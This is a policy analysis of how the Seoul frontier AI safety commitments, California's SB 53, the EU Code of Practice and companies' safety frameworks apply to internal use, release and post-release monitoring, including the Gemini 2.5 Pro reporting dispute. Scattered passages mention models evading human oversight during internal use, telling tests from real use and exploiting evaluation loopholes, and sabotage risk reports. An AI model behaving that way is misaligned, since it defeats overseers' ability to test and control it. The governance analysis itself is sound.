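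The Seoul text never mentions internal use, but there are good reasons to think that it covers models before release. The signatories promise to "develop and deploy" frontier AI responsibly, and the footnote defining frontier AI doesn't require that a model be public. Paragraph III refers to unreleased model weights, which would make little sense if the commitments applied only after release. The drafting history also supports this reading. The chapter *Responsible capability scaling* in the UK government's 2023 guide for companies warned that a high-risk system could do harm if it leaked or was stolen, or "during internal deployment". The British officials who helped to prepare the Seoul text the next year presumably knew of this concern.

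An unreleased frontier model therefore falls under the general duty to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle". It is less clear whether the company must finish an assessment before its employees start using the model, because that depends on whether internal use counts as "deploying". Bengio and colleagues count it, but California law does not. If it doesn't count, the company would still have to assess the model at some point, but could do so after months of internal use.

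### Where the danger arises and what the companies promised

Some commentators think attention to public launches is misplaced because most severe risk arises earlier. When Google published its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one objection to its critics was that internal use is more dangerous than release, so launch is a poor time for disclosure.

Kwon and Casper give several reasons to worry about internal use. Companies often work with "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. Employees may also let a model read private code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems, none of which a public chatbot can do on the company's servers. Outsiders see very little of this, because a model without outside users gets no user reports, press coverage or independent tests. Internal use can also have large consequences, above all when a company uses its best model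 to design the next one. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI generated about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. If a model with hidden faults helps to build its successor, the faults could spread before any outsider has seen either model.

This argument is stronger for some of the severe risks named at Seoul than for others. A model could well evade human oversight inside the company that built it, where it has the most access and the fewest restrictions. But a terrorist group seeking a biological weapon can't use a model that only employees can reach unless somebody steals it or an insider helps, so the danger of weapons misuse rises sharply on release. Whether most severe risk comes before release therefore depends on how likely loss of control is compared with misuse, and people who study AI risk disagree about that.

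The usual reply is that the promise of public reporting mainly serves people who can use a model. Google's critics accepted this focus on release. In an open letter to Google DeepMind, the campaign group PauseAI (2025) asked the company to adopt a definition under which a publicly accessible model counts as deployed. On this view, a company can't excuse a late report by saying that its internal risks are greater, because it made a promise about release and others are entitled to hold it to that promise.

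The two positions are compatible because they concern different duties. The duties to assess a frontier model, compare it with the thresholds and protect its weights apply before release, and the first argument is a reason to take them seriously. The promise of public reporting is harder to apply to a model that nobody outside the company can use. Read literally, it has no exception for unreleased models, but it also has no deadline, so a company can wait until release without breaking it. Paragraph VII provides for earlier, more private disclosure. It says companies "should still share" the details they cannot publish with trusted actors, such as their home governments, though this too applies only "as appropriate".

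*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers disclose four categories of information about models they use internally: what the model can do, how the company uses it, what safety measures apply and who is responsible for it. Companies could put some of this in public system cards and the rest in private reports to regulators. A signatory could use the same list to honour paragraph VII for an unreleased model.

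In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, so mathematicians could read the model's work but not use it. If deployment begins with outside access, OpenAI had not deployed the model, but on Bengio and colleagues' definition it had. The choice of definition affects only when OpenAI had to assess the model's risks. Assuming the model was at least as capable as the best public ones, which its results make likely, OpenAI had to assess its risks and secure its weights in either case. The commitments didn't clearly require a public report on the model at that point.

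In November Anthropic announced an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work on making AI more capable. The Seoul text does not require such a pause, but the pause gives the company time to study a model before the internal use that worries critics most. If "deploying" included internal use, paragraph I of the commitments would require something close to this. The announcement covered only capabilities research, not every task that employees might give a new model.

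### Limited and public release

In a limited release, a company gives a model to chosen outsiders, such as a few business customers. The Seoul text has no term for this, but the firm duty to assess a model "before deploying" should apply because outsiders are using it. Giving a model to outside testers is different. Under Paragraph I, a company should consider evaluations by third parties and governments in its risk assessment, and those evaluators need access to the model. If their access counted as deployment, the company would have to complete its assessment before letting them contribute to it.

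A company may be justified in doing a lighter risk assessment for a small audience, but not in skipping it. Under paragraph I, assessments take account of the deployment context, and a footnote allows thresholds to depend on that context. A company might reasonably give fifty vetted laboratories a model that it would withhold from everyone else. If it later released the model to the public, it could not rely on its assessment of the limited release.

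The duties are strongest for a public release. Before the launch, the company has to assess the model and compare it with the thresholds, and neither step is qualified by "as appropriate". The promise to report capabilities and limitations also clearly applies. It can still be unclear when a public release has taken place, which became the main question when Google called its first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental".

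### After release

The duty to keep managing a model's risks after release comes from the lifecycle wording, the promise in paragraph II to monitor how close a model is to a threshold, and paragraph V. No sentence in the commitments is devoted to released models. Under paragraph V, companies keep investing in their methods, and this "should include processes to assess and monitor the adequacy of mitigations". They should also identify further safeguards as needed so that risks "remain below" the thresholds. The word "remain" implies that this work continues for as long as people use the model.

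This duty is weaker than the one before deployment. A company has to have a monitoring process, but the text doesn't specify how often to check a model or what changes call for a fresh assessment. It also contains no explicit promise to withdraw a model. If a company discovered after launch that a model had crossed a threshold and that no safeguard would help, the relevant promise would be the one "not to develop or deploy". Keeping a dangerous model available is a form of deployment, so the promise ought to cover withdrawal, but a company could argue that it had already deployed the model in good faith. The OECD's recommendation is clearer. It calls for mechanisms, as appropriate, that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

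Monitoring after release has become more important since 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Tests before release have therefore become less reliable, and a company that relied on them alone could miss a dangerous ability.

### How California and the EU treat the same stages

Later legislation separates these stages more precisely. The statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, except where the main purpose of doing so is to develop or evaluate the model. The duty to publish a report on a new model begins only with deployment in this sense.

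SB 53 deals with internal use separately, in provisions for "large frontier developers". These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model above the law's computing threshold. Their published frameworks must describe how they review risks and safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, traces that last provision to growing concern about AI systems that evade their controls. The companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

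Kwon and Casper find gaps in these rules. SB 53 doesn't define "extensively", so a company can decide that its internal use is not yet extensive. The state receives summaries rather than the underlying test data, and nobody independent verifies them. New York's RAISE Act, as it stood in January 2026, imposed similar duties and also left "extensively" undefined, but it required developers to register, which tells the state which companies to watch. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, had no means of enforcement against a company that used a model only internally.

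The EU's Code of Practice is closer to the Seoul wording. It is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, commits signatories to assess and reduce risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including during development. They run lighter tests at trigger points that they define in advance, for example by training computation, stage of development or number of users with access. They go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that each company still chooses how much risk to accept, as under the Seoul commitments. But because the company sets its criteria beforehand, it can't relax them just before a launch.

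The Code also requires a company to send the EU's AI Office a report on how it has used a model, including to develop other models. But the report is due when the company places the model on the market. If a model stays inside the company, the AI Office may receive only the general framework.

| Stage | Seoul commitments | SB 53, for large developers | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Assess "as appropriate" and secure the weights | Framework must cover risk thresholds and security for unreleased weights | Lighter tests at trigger points the company has set |
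| Internal use | Covered by "across the AI lifecycle", with no fixed date or report | Review before "extensive" use, and regular confidential summaries to the state | Use only if risks are acceptable, and describe the use in the report due at market launch |
| Release | Assess before deploying and report publicly, with no deadline for the report | Publish a report before or at the same time as deployment | Full assessment before market launch and a report to the AI Office |
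| After release | Monitor whether safeguards are adequate | Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Monitor the model, report serious incidents, and restrict or withdraw it if necessary |

The Code's provisions on internal use matter only if the AI Act applies to models that a company has not released, and Pistillo considers this an open question. The Act applies to companies that put AI systems "into service" in the EU, which can include a company's own use, and in some circumstances to systems whose output people use there. The provision on output might cover a case like OpenAI's manuscripts, which anyone in Europe can read. But the Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing done before a product is launched or put into service.

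Kwon and Casper regard the research exemption as narrow because of the word "sole". A model that also writes the company's commercial software would fall outside it. A company that reserved its strongest model for AI research would have a better claim to the exemption, although critics consider that internal use the most dangerous. The Seoul commitments contain no research exemption, so a signatory's promise to assess such a model still applies even if the Act does not.

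## How did the signatories decide which of their own models count?

The Seoul footnote compares a model with "the most advanced models", which is hard to apply to a product due out next month. Most signatories that published a safety framework therefore wrote a scope clause stating which models or releases it covers. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each wrote a different one, and none simply repeated the Seoul wording.

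The clauses also change quickly. Since METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI have replaced the versions it used, and OpenAI has added a second framework with a different scope.

### Google and the first outside release

Under the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, Google runs its most thorough test, a "critical capability assessment", before "the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model". Staff test the model on specific threats, such as helping someone prepare a chemical attack, and judge how close it is to the capability levels that Google considers dangerous.

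Google defines a frontier model as one whose general abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". This follows the reading of the Seoul footnote that compares a model with its developer's own best, but it also includes models that fall slightly short. Google gives no figure for how close a model must come.

As long as Google's best model is among the best in the industry, it makes little difference whether Google's models are compared with that model or with the whole industry. If Google fell far behind its rivals, its framework would still cover its best model, but the Seoul commitments might not, if they are read as comparing a model with the whole industry. If Google pulled far ahead, a cheaper Google model could match every competitor's best and still be too far below Google's flagship for the framework to cover it, although the Seoul text clearly would.

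Google also doesn't count a version as a "new" model if it stems mainly from the same foundational training run as an earlier version. It gives the later version a lighter check before deciding whether to repeat the full assessment.

"External" means any release to people outside Google, but a footnote lets Google skip the assessment for a "low-risk external deployment", such as access for a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. The glossary limits this exception to small, private releases for particular groups, so a launch that anyone can join does not qualify, regardless of how Google labels it.

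Google's framework only partly covers models that stay inside the company. To guard against misuse by outsiders, Google requires deployment safeguards only for external releases. For risks from AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control, it also covers "high-risk internal deployments", such as employees using a model to automate machine-learning research or build security infrastructure. Google has not promised to screen models that are not on the frontier, but says it "may" do so, using their size, origin and benchmark results to decide whether they need the full assessment. This could catch a smaller model with an unexpected ability.

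### OpenAI and the plausible chance of danger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards do not already address, regardless of how the model ranks. The thresholds cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. As METR quotes the framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021.

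Because the 2021 baseline is fixed, a competitor's launch can't move a model below the line, as it can under the Seoul footnote. The clause also covers a small, cheap model that is alarmingly good at biology. But someone at OpenAI has to judge that danger is plausible before the framework applies, and a careless guess could exempt a model from the tests that would have revealed the mistake.

The reference to existing safeguards can also exclude very capable models. Suppose OpenAI releases a model at the "High" level in biology, with filters and monitoring suited to that level, and two months later releases another with the same biological skill and the same protections. The second release presents no new unaddressed risk, so the clause may not require a fresh assessment. Under paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, the company would still have to assess the second model before deploying it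 if it matched the most advanced models, though it could presumably rely on much of the earlier work.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers frontier models as California's SB 53 defines them and general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act. It applies to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally, where the danger is that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework, unlike the new one, "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

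A model can therefore fall under one framework but not the other. If OpenAI trained a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the European threshold, and it turned out to be unusually good at designing pathogens, the Preparedness Framework would apply. The governance framework would not, unless the European Commission placed the model in the systemic-risk class. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations that proved less capable than expected would fall under the governance framework but perhaps not the Preparedness Framework.

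OpenAI may change the 2025 wording of its clause. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

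### Anthropic and the periodic report

Anthropic's earlier policies relied on thresholds that triggered stronger protections, and the company sometimes added a comparison with a named model. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage by each future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite.

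Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the models Anthropic has publicly deployed by a stated date, including those that aren't at the frontier. That date can be no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic can analyse similar models together.

Anthropic applies a stricter test to internal models. A risk report covers one if Anthropic determines that it could pose risks, from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from automated research, that significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on coverage of unreleased models and discusses a model identified only as "Model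 2" alongside Claude Mythos 5.

Scheduled reports suit a group of models better than a single launch. A model released the day after a coverage date might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months, because Anthropic can take up to 30 days to publish the current report and another six months to publish the next. The policy closes much of this gap for the strongest models. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. If it concludes that an internal model raises much greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Other models have only their system cards until the next Risk Report, but Anthropic must still assess any that are frontier AI before release.

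A policy can also cover many models without imposing strong duties. The old policy committed Anthropic to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new one separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, it might leave AI development to less careful ones. That is a serious argument, but paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments promises to hold back a model that is too risky, with no exception for competition.

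### How xAI's clause changed in sixteen months

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. xAI expected the draft to apply "to future models not currently in development". It therefore covered neither the versions of Grok, xAI's chatbot model, that people were already using nor any version then in training. Many of its thresholds were placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" on a test of virology skills.

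xAI promised an update within three months. In May 2025 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group that keeps a tracker of the Seoul signatories' promises, pointed out that the company had missed its own deadline. The new version came on 20 August. In it, xAI (2025) dropped the limit to future models and referred simply to "AI models such as Grok". It also set real thresholds. xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure.

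On 30 December 2025, two days before California's law took effect, xAI (2025) renamed the document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and said it complied with the law. The renamed document still covered "xAI's AI models, such as Grok".

The version of 30 June 2026 adds the word "frontier", so xAI (2026) now addresses "xAI's frontier AI models, such as Grok". It doesn't define the term. The addition may only reflect the document's title, but it allows the company to argue that a less capable model is outside the framework, which the December wording did not.

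xAI commits to a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. Smaller evaluations "may" follow when it releases an updated model or has a serious incident. The company, which SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports became SpaceXAI in July, released that flagship in August, only a month after the one before it. At that pace, about a dozen flagship models could appear between full assessments. The framework limits the damage by making evaluations a precondition for releasing any covered model to the public, though it leaves open how much of the full process these evaluations involve.

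### Screening tests at Microsoft, Magic and G42

A full assessment of dangerous capabilities is slow and expensive, since it can involve outside experts and custom tests. Some signatories use a cheaper test to decide which models need a full assessment.

Microsoft looks for leading indicators, early signs that a model may have one of the dangerous capabilities on its list. A model that shows them goes on to what Microsoft calls deeper capability assessment. Microsoft then rates each capability low, medium, high or critical, on a scale that METR quotes. For weapons, "low" means the model offers nothing beyond public information, and "critical" includes significantly lowering the barriers for a person with little skill. This approach is sensible if models gain general ability before dangerous ability, but it would miss a model with modest general scores whose training data had made it expert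 in one dangerous subject.

Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programmers, begins its full programme of dangerous-capability testing when a model scores above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. This threshold doesn't require anyone to define "most advanced", and an outsider with access to the model could repeat the test. Like a computing threshold in law, it stays fixed as the industry advances, so nearly any competent coding model will eventually exceed it. However, a coding score is poor evidence of what a model can do in biology, and the company's own list of possible threats includes help with biological weapons.

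G42 presumes that one of its models is safe if it scores below another company's model that has already been judged safe. The reasoning is that a weaker model is very unlikely to be more dangerous than a stronger one that causes no serious harm. This saves companies behind the frontier a lot of repeated work.

The presumption depends on why the outside model was safe. If it lacked dangerous abilities, a weaker model probably lacks them too. But a weaker model without filters could be more dangerous than the outside model if the outside model was safe because of filters its developer added.

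Amazon and Meta apply their duties to models they call "frontier", then check those models against lists of dangerous capabilities. Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of several catastrophic scenarios, such as a small group of unskilled people producing a known chemical weapon. Meta therefore compares a model with other tools after deciding that it is in scope. A model that is in scope could still stay below the threshold because a rival's model or a search engine already offers the same help.

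The table lists the clauses side by side. For Microsoft and the companies below it, the last column refers to the versions METR listed or compared in December 2025.

| Company | What the framework covers | Test for entry | Version and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All public models and some internal ones | Public release, or internal risks well above those already analysed | 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
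| Google | New frontier models | First release outside Google of a model near or above its other models | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Deployments that might be dangerous | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | 2, 15 April 2025 (rewrite reported August 2026) |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Models covered by Californian or EU law | The legal definitions, based largely on training computation | May 2026 |
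| xAI, now SpaceXAI | "Frontier AI models, such as Grok" | None given | 30 June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Models with early signs of dangerous capabilities | Leading indicators, then deeper assessment | December 2025 |
| Magic | Its coding models | Above 50% on LiveCodeBench | December 2025 |
| G42 | Its models, for biological and cyber threats | Presumed safe if below an outside model already judged safe | December 2025 |
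| Amazon | "Amazon frontier model" | Evaluation against critical capability thresholds | December 2025 |
| Meta | "Frontier AI" | Evaluation of whether the model uniquely enables a listed threat | December 2025 |
| Nvidia | Its models, by degree of risk | Capability, intended use and level of autonomy | December 2025 |
| Naver | Loss of control and misuse | No capability threshold | December 2025 |
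| Cohere | Malicious use and harmful outputs | No capability threshold | December 2025 |
| Samsung | AI that runs on its devices | Where the model runs | December 2025 |

### One model under several clauses

Suppose a signatory with a leading flagship launches a cheaper model that it trained separately. The new model is slightly weaker overall but just as good at biology. If "match" in the Seoul footnote allows for small gaps, the commitments cover the new model, and the company has to assess it before launch.

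The signatories' policies would differ in how they treat a new model that is cheaper than its company's flagship, nearly as capable, and skilled in biology. A clause like Google's would require a full assessment because the model is new and close to the company's best. Under OpenAI's, its treatment would depend on whether the flagship's safeguards also protect the cheaper model. A policy like Anthropic's would include it in the next periodic report but require no separate analysis at launch, because it is no more capable than the flagship. G42's method would let the company presume the model safe if a stronger outside model had already passed. Magic's test would consider its programming ability and ignore its skill in biology. xAI's framework provides no way to tell whether the model is "frontier".

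Each company's answer suits its situation fairly well. OpenAI has extensive safeguards to reuse, while G42 can learn from stronger models elsewhere. But the same commitments can lead to a full set of tests at one company and none at another.

### Signatories that took another route

Some signatories published documents that do not address which models are at the frontier. Cohere's framework has "frontier" in its title but, as METR summarises it, covers malicious uses such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs such as insecure code or results that discriminate illegally. These are real problems, and some matter more to Cohere's business customers than pandemics do, but they are very different from the severe risks that governments named in Seoul.

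Nvidia's framework covers cyberattacks and weapons, adds large-scale unlawful discrimination, and sorts models by capability, intended use and autonomy. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all except Cohere's, Nvidia's and Naver's. The Seoul text lets companies base thresholds on something other than capability, so omitting capability thresholds is not in itself a breach, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a model has become too risky.

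Samsung published a framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or another appliance instead of in a data centre. This scope suits a phone maker, but it depends on where a model runs rather than how capable it is, and the most capable models are generally too large for a phone. If Samsung built a frontier model to run on its servers, the framework would not cover it.

IBM summarised the governance practices it already had. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a public list of what the signatories had produced by December 2025, doesn't include IBM's summary or Samsung's document among the twelve frameworks for severe risk.

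Ten months after the deadline, six signatories had still not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The six include all three Chinese signatories, so METR's list of frameworks had none from a Chinese signatory.

A company in this group would have a weak case for arguing that it has no frontier model for a framework to cover, because the promise to publish a framework applies to the whole company. It could comply easily by adapting METR's draft example, "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI", to explain when it would start full testing. Magic's policy and G42's presumption similarly leave weaker models alone and give some idea of what would change that.

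### What outside assessors measured

METR lists the companies that have published a framework, and warns that listing a framework doesn't amount to endorsing it. In 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52 per cent.

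The frameworks in SaferAI's study most often lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk, capability thresholds for pausing development, and systematic searches for unknown risks. All of these affect what happens once a model is in scope, so a company could cover every model it makes and still score badly, for example if its tests had no clear consequences. A scope clause that excludes the relevant model matters more for the Seoul commitments, because even demanding thresholds then achieve little. A total score across 65 criteria can hide such a clause.

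### May a company set its own scope?

One argument that each signatory may decide for itself which of its models count is that someone has to choose the benchmarks, dates and margins the footnote omits, and only the developer has the information to do so before a launch. The signatories' businesses also differ so much that a rule suited to Google would fit Samsung badly, and a uniform test strict enough to be useful might have kept many of them from signing.

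The case against letting a company's framework decide which of its models count is that the companies agreed to a definition, however vague, that doesn't let signatories substitute their own categories. The duties for individual models apply to all frontier AI, whether or not the company's framework mentions it. If a framework's scope were final, xAI's February 2025 draft would have met the commitments while covering no existing model. A company could also avoid all of these duties by writing a narrow clause, which would make the promise not to deploy a dangerous model meaningless.

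The second answer is better on the main point, though the first is partly right. The text leaves open how a company should recognise a frontier model, so each company may choose its own method, but it can't exclude a model that plainly matches the best in the world. On this view, Google's reference to its own models is acceptable as long as Google stays near the top. OpenAI's clause is acceptable if the company at least briefly assesses each new leading model before relying on old safeguards. xAI's first draft was not acceptable, at least as a full description of the company's obligations.

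A model can therefore be covered by the Seoul commitments but not by its company's framework, or the other way around. Anthropic's Risk Reports include public models that count as frontier AI only under the May 2024 reading of the footnote, so under any other reading the company is bound by its own policy alone for those models.

California's SB 53, as METR quotes it, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that applies to its frontier models. The law defines that term, so the company can't choose a narrower scope. It also has a reason not to choose a wider one, because the state could hold it to any extra promises. This may help explain why some companies now keep two documents. OpenAI put its legal obligations in one and left practices that go beyond the law in the other, and Anthropic likewise handles legal requirements that differ from its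 Responsible Scaling Policy in separate compliance frameworks.

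## Does a release labelled "experimental" count as deployment?

A company can decide in advance which models it will assess by writing a scope clause, and it can also label individual releases. The best-known dispute over the Seoul commitments began with such a label. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as "experimental" and published no safety report with it.

### From the release to the fuller report

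Google launched the model on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper from the campaign group that later organised a protest letter, dates free public access to the same day. TIME reported in August 2025 that Google rolled the model out to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, soon after the launch, and wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

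On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because it considered the model an experimental release, though it had already run safety tests. She said the company uses experimental releases to make a model available in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and publishes the card when the production version launches.

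Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* on 9 April that no further documentation had appeared. The day before, a Google DeepMind spokesperson had told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that more documentation was "forthcoming". Google had not answered their question about whether it had submitted the model to the UK AI Security Institute or the US AI Safety Institute, government bodies that test advanced models. It had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute.

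Google published the first card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025) counted six pages in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, while TIME counted eight. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a more detailed report "once per model family". On 28 April, 34 days after the release, it added 17 pages on specific evaluations and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. It published a longer technical report in late June.

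### The lawmakers' letter and Google's replies

On 29 August PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to press reports that day, 60 British parliamentarians had signed it, and the letter's page now lists 63. They come from more than ten parties and include two bishops, a former defence secretary and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

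In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the signatories reject the idea that the word "experimental" changes what Google owed. If anyone on the internet can use a frontier system, they write, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They ask Google for three things:

- a definition of deployment under which a publicly accessible model counts as deployed
- a specific timeline for publishing safety evaluation reports on all future models
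- a clear account, for each release, of which government agencies and independent testers took part, and when.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It said that its models go through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. It also told TIME that the model's outside recipients were UK AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But UK AISI received it only after 25 March.

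Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was worried about other companies too and had chosen Google because its AI laboratory is in London. He said voluntary commitments were "just not working" and called for regulation. Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would require leading companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation.

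### Can a public release be a test?

In the statements that TIME and Fortune reported, Google did not argue that an experimental release falls outside the Seoul commitments. Doshi used the label to explain when the company publishes a card. Any signatory could still make that argument, and it has some support in the text. Paragraph I allows for outside evaluators who use a model before the company deploys it, and users who try an unfinished model and send comments might seem to do the same job on a larger scale.

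People who use a public experimental release mostly aren't acting as evaluators. An evaluator looks for dangerous behaviour and reports it to the developer, whereas someone who opens a free chatbot usually wants help with a task and may never send feedback. The risk is also the same as in a full launch, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can get it from an experimental model as easily as from a finished one, and a company that admits everyone cannot keep that person out.

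Google's use of the labels also shows how little they depended on the model. When it published the first model card in April, it called the model "Preview". In May it released a newer version and, in a footnote to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), renamed the older one "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" so that readers could tell the two apart. The same model had been experimental, then a preview, then experimental again. If the label determined whether Google had deployed the model, its duty to assess the model would have changed each time the label did.

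An experimental release can also continue indefinitely. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's public list, includes cards for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite but none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released "as an experimental model only", according to a footnote. Some of 2.0 Pro's test results appeared later, as a comparison in the card for 2.5 Pro. But under the policy Doshi described, a company could keep its best model experimental for as long as people found it useful and never reach the launch that requires a card.

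The signatories of the letter had the better argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their definition works less well for a release to chosen customers, because outsiders can put a model to real use without it being publicly accessible. A better test would be who can get access and whether they use the model for their own purposes or mainly to examine it. By that test, Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, or a few days later at most.

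### Late publication

The meaning of "deployment" matters less to the accusation than the letter implies, because only one of the disputed duties, the assessment before "deploying" in paragraph I, depends on that word. The promise to report capabilities and limitations has no deadline, so read literally it allows a report three weeks after launch. Google published benchmark results at launch, and its card covers the model's intended uses and known limitations.

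In its paper, PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of paragraph I by publishing its first report almost a month after the release. The open letter is less careful. It describes the "minimal" card as appearing a month later, which fits the update of 28 April better than the card of 16 April.

In an online discussion of the letter, one participant argued that most people would take a promise to report to mean reporting by the day of deployment. A company that meant something else could have said so when it signed, for instance by promising a report within two months. This seems right about how the public understood the pledge, but it is more a reason to criticise Google than to find that Google violated its wording.

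The pace of the field strengthens the complaint. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, the day Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The May version of that card gives scores for o3 and the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on seven benchmarks, and o3 scores higher on five. The public therefore had no safety report during the weeks when Gemini 2.5 Pro was, in PauseAI's words, "arguably the most capable" model that any company had released.

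Another commenter in the same discussion preferred a deadline one month after release, because a launch-day deadline would make companies rush their evaluations and lead safety staff to prioritise badly. Google's first card would have met a one-month deadline, and the fuller one would have missed it by a few days. But a company can publish later without testing later, and one that has finished testing before launch should already have most of the report.

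### Assessment before release

Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought the late, thin model card suggested that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing". He also allowed that Google might have finished testing but now held back its results until a model reached all users, which fits Doshi's account. If Google hadn't finished, it might have broken paragraph I, because the duty to assess a model before deploying it is firm.

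Google says it ran two kinds of internal tests before the release. Developers tested the model throughout training, and staff outside the development team ran separate "assurance evaluations". According to the card, an internal council reviewed the assurance results and decided whether to release. The tests mostly covered ordinary harmful content, such as hate speech or sexual material. In automated text tests, for example, the March version broke Google's rules 7 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

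The severe risks that the Seoul commitments address require different tests, and the card is less reassuring about those. Google sets an alert threshold well below each "critical capability level", its term for a capability level it considers dangerous. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. Google was therefore confident, based on its tests of Gemini 2.0, that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level.

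In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical level but passed the alert threshold for helping people carry out major cyberattacks. On a new set of cyber challenges, the March version solved 6 of 8 easy ones, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, with "hard" meaning the level of an experienced professional. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, so it planned more frequent testing and sped up its work on safeguards. Google did not say in the model card whether it ran these tests before or after 25 March.

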